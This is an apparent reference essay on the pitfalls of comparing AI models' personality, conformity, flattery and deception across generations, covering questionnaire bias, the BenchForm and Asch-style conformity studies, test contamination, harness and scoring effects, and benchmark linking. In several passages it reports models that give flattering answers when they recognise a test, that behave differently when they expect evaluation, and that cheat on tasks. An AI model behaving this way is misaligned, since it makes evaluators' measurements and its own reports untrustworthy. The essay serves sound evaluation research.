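Researchers have often given models questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being an extravert and being an introvert. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, this bias was equivalent to rating both kinds of statement 3.75 on average for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 3.3 for GPT-4 (this reference's conversion of the published scores). On a questionnaire with only extravert statements, GPT-4 would therefore look more introverted than GPT-3.5 even if the two models differed only in how readily they agree.

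The researchers also asked each model to answer as 100 different fictional people. When real people answer this questionnaire, their answers fall into five groups that match the five traits, but the models' answers did not. On an index where 0.95 is acceptable, the five-trait pattern fitted GPT-4's answers at 0.58 or below. Human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short, at 0.71, which makes GPT-4's result less damning. But when the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and stayed at 0.55 or below for GPT-4.

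Sühr and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire was not invariant between people and models. They could not test whether it was invariant across models, because that test requires a pattern that first fits each model reasonably well.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, got more encouraging results from 18 models. They simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats, then checked whether two Big Five questionnaires gave these respondents similar scores. The average correlation between the questionnaires was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B, 0.82 for the version trained to follow instructions, and 0.90 for GPT-4o. If a trend starts with models that lack this training, its first scores would therefore mean almost nothing.

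Even the 0.90 shows only that GPT-4o plays a given character consistently across two questionnaires. It doesn't show that the questionnaires can compare GPT-4o with its successor, just as an actor's consistency in a role doesn't show how that actor differs from others.

### Most differences between models come from how they use the scale

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) studied differences between models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

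The questionnaire measures neuroticism with statements such as "I worry about things" and reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". People who agree with the first kind mostly disagree with the second, and their average ratings of the two kinds correlate at −0.82. Across models, the correlation is +0.68, because some models rate nearly every statement high and others rate nearly every statement low.

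This correlation roughly estimates the share of variation that comes from response bias, a general tendency toward one end of the scale. If the correlation is r and the two averages vary equally, the share is about (1 + r)/2. Among models, the correlations for the five traits run from 0.61 to 0.81, which gives the 81 to 90 percent that Meyer and colleagues report. For people, the share is 9 to 16 percent.

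Bias may also account for a large share of the variation in scores because the models differ little in the traits themselves, and most of them did score near the midpoint. The sample was also far from the frontier. It included 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five models gave the same number for every statement. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the others but still did not answer as people do.

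Researchers can separate a model's bias toward agreeing from its neuroticism by giving equal weight to worried and calm statements. Suppose, in an invented example, that an old model's average agreement rating is 4.0 for the worried statements and 3.4 for the calm ones, and its successor's averages are 3.6 and 3.0. Adding half the difference between the two averages to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives an estimate of neuroticism, which is 3.3 for both models. Subtracting 3 from half their sum gives an estimate of the bias, which falls from 0.7 to 0.3. A questionnaire with only worried statements would have shown a 0.4-point fall in neuroticism.

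### Answering in a socially desirable way

Balancing the statements doesn't help if a model picks whichever answer makes it look good. Such a model disagrees that it worries and agrees that it stays calm, just as a calm person would.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number of questions in each prompt, since several questions together look more like a personality test than one does. Given only five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for GPT-3.5.

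The models gave more flattering answers when each prompt contained more questions. The table shows the average shift from one question per prompt to ten, in standard deviations of human scores.

| Earlier model | Shift | Later model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | Llama 3 70B | 0.98 |

The measured difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 could change by about 0.8 standard deviations depending on whether the researcher asked questions one at a time or ten at a time. That is close to the size of the whole rise in anxiety among American students between 1952 and 1993.

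Salecha and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models have more of this bias. Two pairs of models from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence for a trend, and size may explain part of it. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 0.29, while the larger Claude 3 Opus, from the same generation, shifted by 0.62. The dates in the paper are also unreliable, because it places all the experiments between August and December 2023 but one of the Claude snapshots is dated February 2024.

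### A questionnaire written for models

The problem may be that human personality traits are the wrong ones to ask a model about. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits, with reliabilities of at least .93.

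He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them. On average, models' self-ratings correlated at only .09 with people's ratings of their behavior. Claude Opus 4.6's self-ratings were about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model's, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity (.40), but a model's self-rated verbosity had almost no relation to how many words it wrote (r = .12).

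On some of the questionnaire's items, models rated a statement about themselves, and on others they chose what they would do in a scenario. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (r = −.07).

With 25 models, the estimates for single traits are imprecise. The correlation for guardedness was −.14, with a confidence interval from −.49 to .16. The study also compared models from many developers, and self-descriptions might track behavior better within one developer's series. Until someone shows that they do, a change in how successive models describe themselves is poor evidence that their behavior changed.

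### Asch's experiment with AI models

Conformity experiments avoid this problem by measuring what a model does. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers each question alone. It then sees the same question with the answers of six invented participants and gives its own answer last, as Asch's students did.

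In one version, the group gives a wrong answer. In another, the group first answers several questions correctly, which should build trust, and then gives a wrong answer. In a third, the group is wrong at first and then gives the right answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly in the group.

| Model | Group is wrong | Group is wrong after being right | Group is right after being wrong |
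|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |

Successive Llama releases can be compared at two sizes. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the rate fell in the first two versions of the test and rose in the third. In the third version, a model can only make an error by rejecting what the group says, so the rate there doesn't measure conformity in Asch's sense. All three results are therefore consistent with Llama 3.1 being less willing to follow others, whether they are right or wrong.

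It is less clear how much of the change comes from group influence. A model whose answers vary between attempts will get some questions right the first time and wrong the second, even without a group, and BenchForm's conformity rate counts these errors as conformity. The questions also differ between models, because each rate covers only those the model answered correctly alone. If Llama 3.1 solved more of the hard ones, its rate would include questions on which its confidence was lower. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models reliably answer correctly alone.

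### Conformity rates since BenchForm

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) reports results for 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including a written version of Asch's line-judgment test. When seven other participants gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time on average. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so 40.8 percent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 percent. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the average would be 10.8 percent (this reference's calculation), so adding or dropping one model could look like a modest trend.

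Models also reacted differently from people to the details of the experiment. In Asch's work, one correct ally reduced conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. When Soffer and colleagues tested models, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An AI model and a student may therefore conform equally often for different reasons.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six then-current models in October 2026. They replaced Asch's lines with sentences that had a missing word, because predicting words is natural for a language model. Each model filled each blank 100 times. The researchers then asked it to choose from options that included its most frequent word and a less frequent one, first alone and then after up to ten other participants had all picked the less frequent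 one.

The results depended heavily on the alternative word. When the model often chose that word by itself, ten participants raised its share by 49 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the word had a similar meaning but the model never chose it by itself, the increase was 30 points. When the word largely changed the meaning of the sentence, there was no increase.

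The last condition is the closest to Asch's, where the wrong answer was plainly wrong. It can't show a trend, because every model is already at the bottom of the scale. The first condition leaves room for change, but it is fairly sensible to go along with others about which of two good words is better. The researchers also built the questions from each model's own answers, so no two models took quite the same test. Gemini 4 Argon had only two questions in the first condition, while Claude Opus 5.5 had eight.

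Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. In BenchForm, Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong group far more often than the 70B version did. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports the opposite, with no conformity from the 8B model and 100 percent from the 70B model when the participants had names. Since the two studies rank the same two models in opposite order, we can't expect comparisons between studies to detect a smaller difference between generations.

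These experiments don't support a trend across model generations, although a cross-temporal meta-analysis would still fit a line to them. BenchForm's five main models averaged 23.5 percent when the group was simply wrong, Soffer and colleagues found 13.3 percent, and the newest study found either 49 points or zero. The best evidence on generational change is still the single step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which covers only one developer.

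Researchers could do much better now, because several generations of open-weight models are available. They could ask every generation the same questions, repeating each one with and without the group, and analyze only the questions that all the models answer correctly alone. If conformity fell with each generation in several model families, that would be good evidence of a trend. If it fell in one family and rose in another, developers' choices would be a more likely explanation than a general effect of progress.

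### Models that have read the test

Descriptions of Asch's experiment probably appear many times in a language model's training data. *FATE-5* (2026) notes that widely available questionnaire items may appear there too. A newer model's training data can include questions written after its predecessor was trained, so what a test measures may gradually change even if nobody edits it.

Memorizing the exact wording is only part of the problem. Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the personality questions and found about as much bias as before. The models seem to have recognized the kind of test, which paraphrasing doesn't change.

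Researchers can check whether a model is familiar with particular test questions by writing new ones of the same kind. Suppose a model trained before the original test was published flatters users on 30 percent of both the original and the new questions, while its successor does so on 12 percent of the original questions and 26 percent of the new ones. The successor improved by 18 points on the original questions but only 4 on the new ones. Either it learned the answers to the published test or its developer trained it to do well on similar questions, and in both cases the 4-point improvement is a better guide to how it treats users.

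This comparison depends on the old model's score on the new questions. If the old model had scored 44 percent on them, the new questions would just be more likely to elicit flattery, and the successor would have improved by 18 points on both sets.

### Models that recognize they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change results even when every question is new. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. This shows that training can change awareness a lot, but a single run doesn't establish how fast awareness rises from one released model to the next.

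A change in how often models recognize tests can distort a measured trend. Suppose a model deceives the user in 20 percent of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and 5 percent when it does. If it recognizes 2 percent of tests, the measured deception rate is 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 5, or 19.7 percent. If it recognizes 20.6 percent, the rate is 16.9 percent. The model would seem almost 3 points more honest, although its behavior in each situation is the same.

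If models that recognized the test never deceived anyone, the deception rate would fall from 19.6 to 15.9 percent. Under these assumptions, a rise in awareness of this size can explain a fall of at most about a fifth. A drop by half would need another explanation, unless many models recognize tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. That is quite possible, so the true limit is hard to know.

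Excluding the cases in which a model mentions a test may not make results comparable across models. Models probably recognize the most artificial scenarios first, and those may also be the scenarios most likely to elicit the tested behavior. The remaining cases would then contain a different mix of scenarios for each model, which is a composition effect.

It is better to vary awareness of being tested deliberately. When Salecha and colleagues told models that they were taking a personality survey, even their answers to single questions became more flattering. Researchers could run every scenario with and without such a statement, on both the old and the new model. If the statement changes the new model's behavior much more than the old model's, any difference between the two generations is probably due in part to how they respond to being observed. Awareness doesn't always improve behavior.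 In the study with named participants, GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the names but conformed much more when it expected an evaluation afterward.

### How much the harness and the scoring matter

The most striking measurements of harness effects come from capability tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Anyone who compared an older model on the first harness with Astra on the second would have mistaken this 37-point difference between harnesses for progress between models.

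Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, which measures how well AI models work on their own, expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported horizons from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, a roughly 24-fold difference, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

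These are capability tests, so flattery or deception might not shift by as much. But the same kinds of choice clearly affect behavior too. When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, conformity fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. A new harness that switches reasoning on by default could halve a conformity rate even if the model stays the same.

Studies of conformity use different scoring rules. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions correctly alone. When it answers them alone again, it gets 8 wrong, and 3 of those wrong answers match the one the group will give. With the group present, it gets 20 wrong, and 15 of those match the group's answer. BenchForm's rule gives a conformity rate of 20 percent. Soffer and colleagues count only answers that match the group's, which gives 15 percent. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou subtract how often the model picks the group's answer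 alone, which gives 12 percentage points. The last rule is best for comparing model generations because it removes ordinary inconsistency, which may differ between models.

Many researchers now use AI models as graders, and a grader can be part of the instrument too. In Contreras's study, the AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with the number of words in a reply, while people's ratings correlated at only .44. If a successor model writes longer replies, AI judges' ratings of verbosity may therefore rise more than people's would. When researchers replace the judge with a newer model, they should have the new judge grade the old replies as well, so that one judge has scored both generations.

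### Linking tests through shared tasks

Tests eventually become too easy or too familiar, and researchers replace them. Comparing a model scored on the old test with one scored on the new test then requires a link between the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with newer data.

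The underlying idea comes from the theory of exams, which has long used formulas like this one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

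Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an old benchmark, model B scores 88 percent on the old benchmark and 50 percent on a new one, and model C scores 88 percent on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, a score of 88 percent means that a model's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B, so C is 4 units above A even though A and C never took the same benchmark.

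The units are arbitrary, so an index can use any scale. If the new benchmark's slope were 2, C would be only 1 unit above B. Three models can't determine the slopes, so in practice researchers need many overlapping models and benchmarks.

The method assumes that one capability accounts for the scores on every benchmark, apart from chance. It also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. Model B is the anchor in the example, so an error in its score also affects the estimates for later models. If B had been trained on some of the old questions and would otherwise have scored 73 percent, its true capability would be 1 unit above A's, and C's would be 3 units above A's instead of 4. A changed harness can cause the same kind of error.

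Epoch's researchers found that estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though their method doesn't use dates. This is reassuring, because badly linked benchmarks could easily have produced jumps where one replaced another. But a steady distortion, such as slowly increasing contamination, could also produce a straight line.

### Whether flattery or deception could have a common scale

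The same formula could in principle apply to behavior. Each model would have a tendency to flatter, and each test would have a level of temptation at which half the replies are flattering. Researchers could then compare a model that took a 2024 test with one that took a 2026 test on the same scale.

The assumption of a single dimension is much harder to defend for behavioral tests. A model that does well on one difficult benchmark usually does well on others, but a model that flatters users about one subject may not flatter them about another. Suppose an old model flatters users about their code 40 percent of the time and about their poems 20 percent of the time, and its successor does the reverse. A single scale would give the two models about the same score and hide both changes. The conformity experiments already show something similar, because the two Llama 3.1 models swap rank order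 between studies.

Developers can also make a test less comparable across models by training against particular behaviors. If a company trains its model to stop praising bad poems, the poem test becomes less tempting for that model than for others and no longer works as an anchor. Differences in capability can affect scores too. A weak model may score low on a deception test because it can't think of a convincing lie, so a higher score for its successor might mean that the successor is more able to deceive, more inclined to, or both.

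Rare behaviors are hard to compare across models on any scale. If one model deceives users in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and its successor in 1 of every 10,000, a test with 1,000 conversations will often record zero for both. Researchers could get measurable rates by using scenarios that make deception more likely, but the model that deceives more in those scenarios may deceive less in ordinary ones.

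A more modest link could still be useful when researchers have to replace one version of a behavioral test with another. They could run both versions on several old models and check whether a single conversion works for all of them. In the earlier example, an old model flattered users in 30 percent of conversations on the old harness and 42 percent on the new one, so the odds of flattery were 1.69 times as high on the new harness. If the same factor applied to two other old models that scored 20 and 10 percent on the old harness, they would score about 30 and 16 percent on the new one.

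If they did, the successor's 45 percent on the new harness would correspond to about 33 percent on the old one, even if nobody could run the old version any more. If they instead scored 15 and 35 percent, no single conversion would work, and researchers should report the results from the two versions separately.
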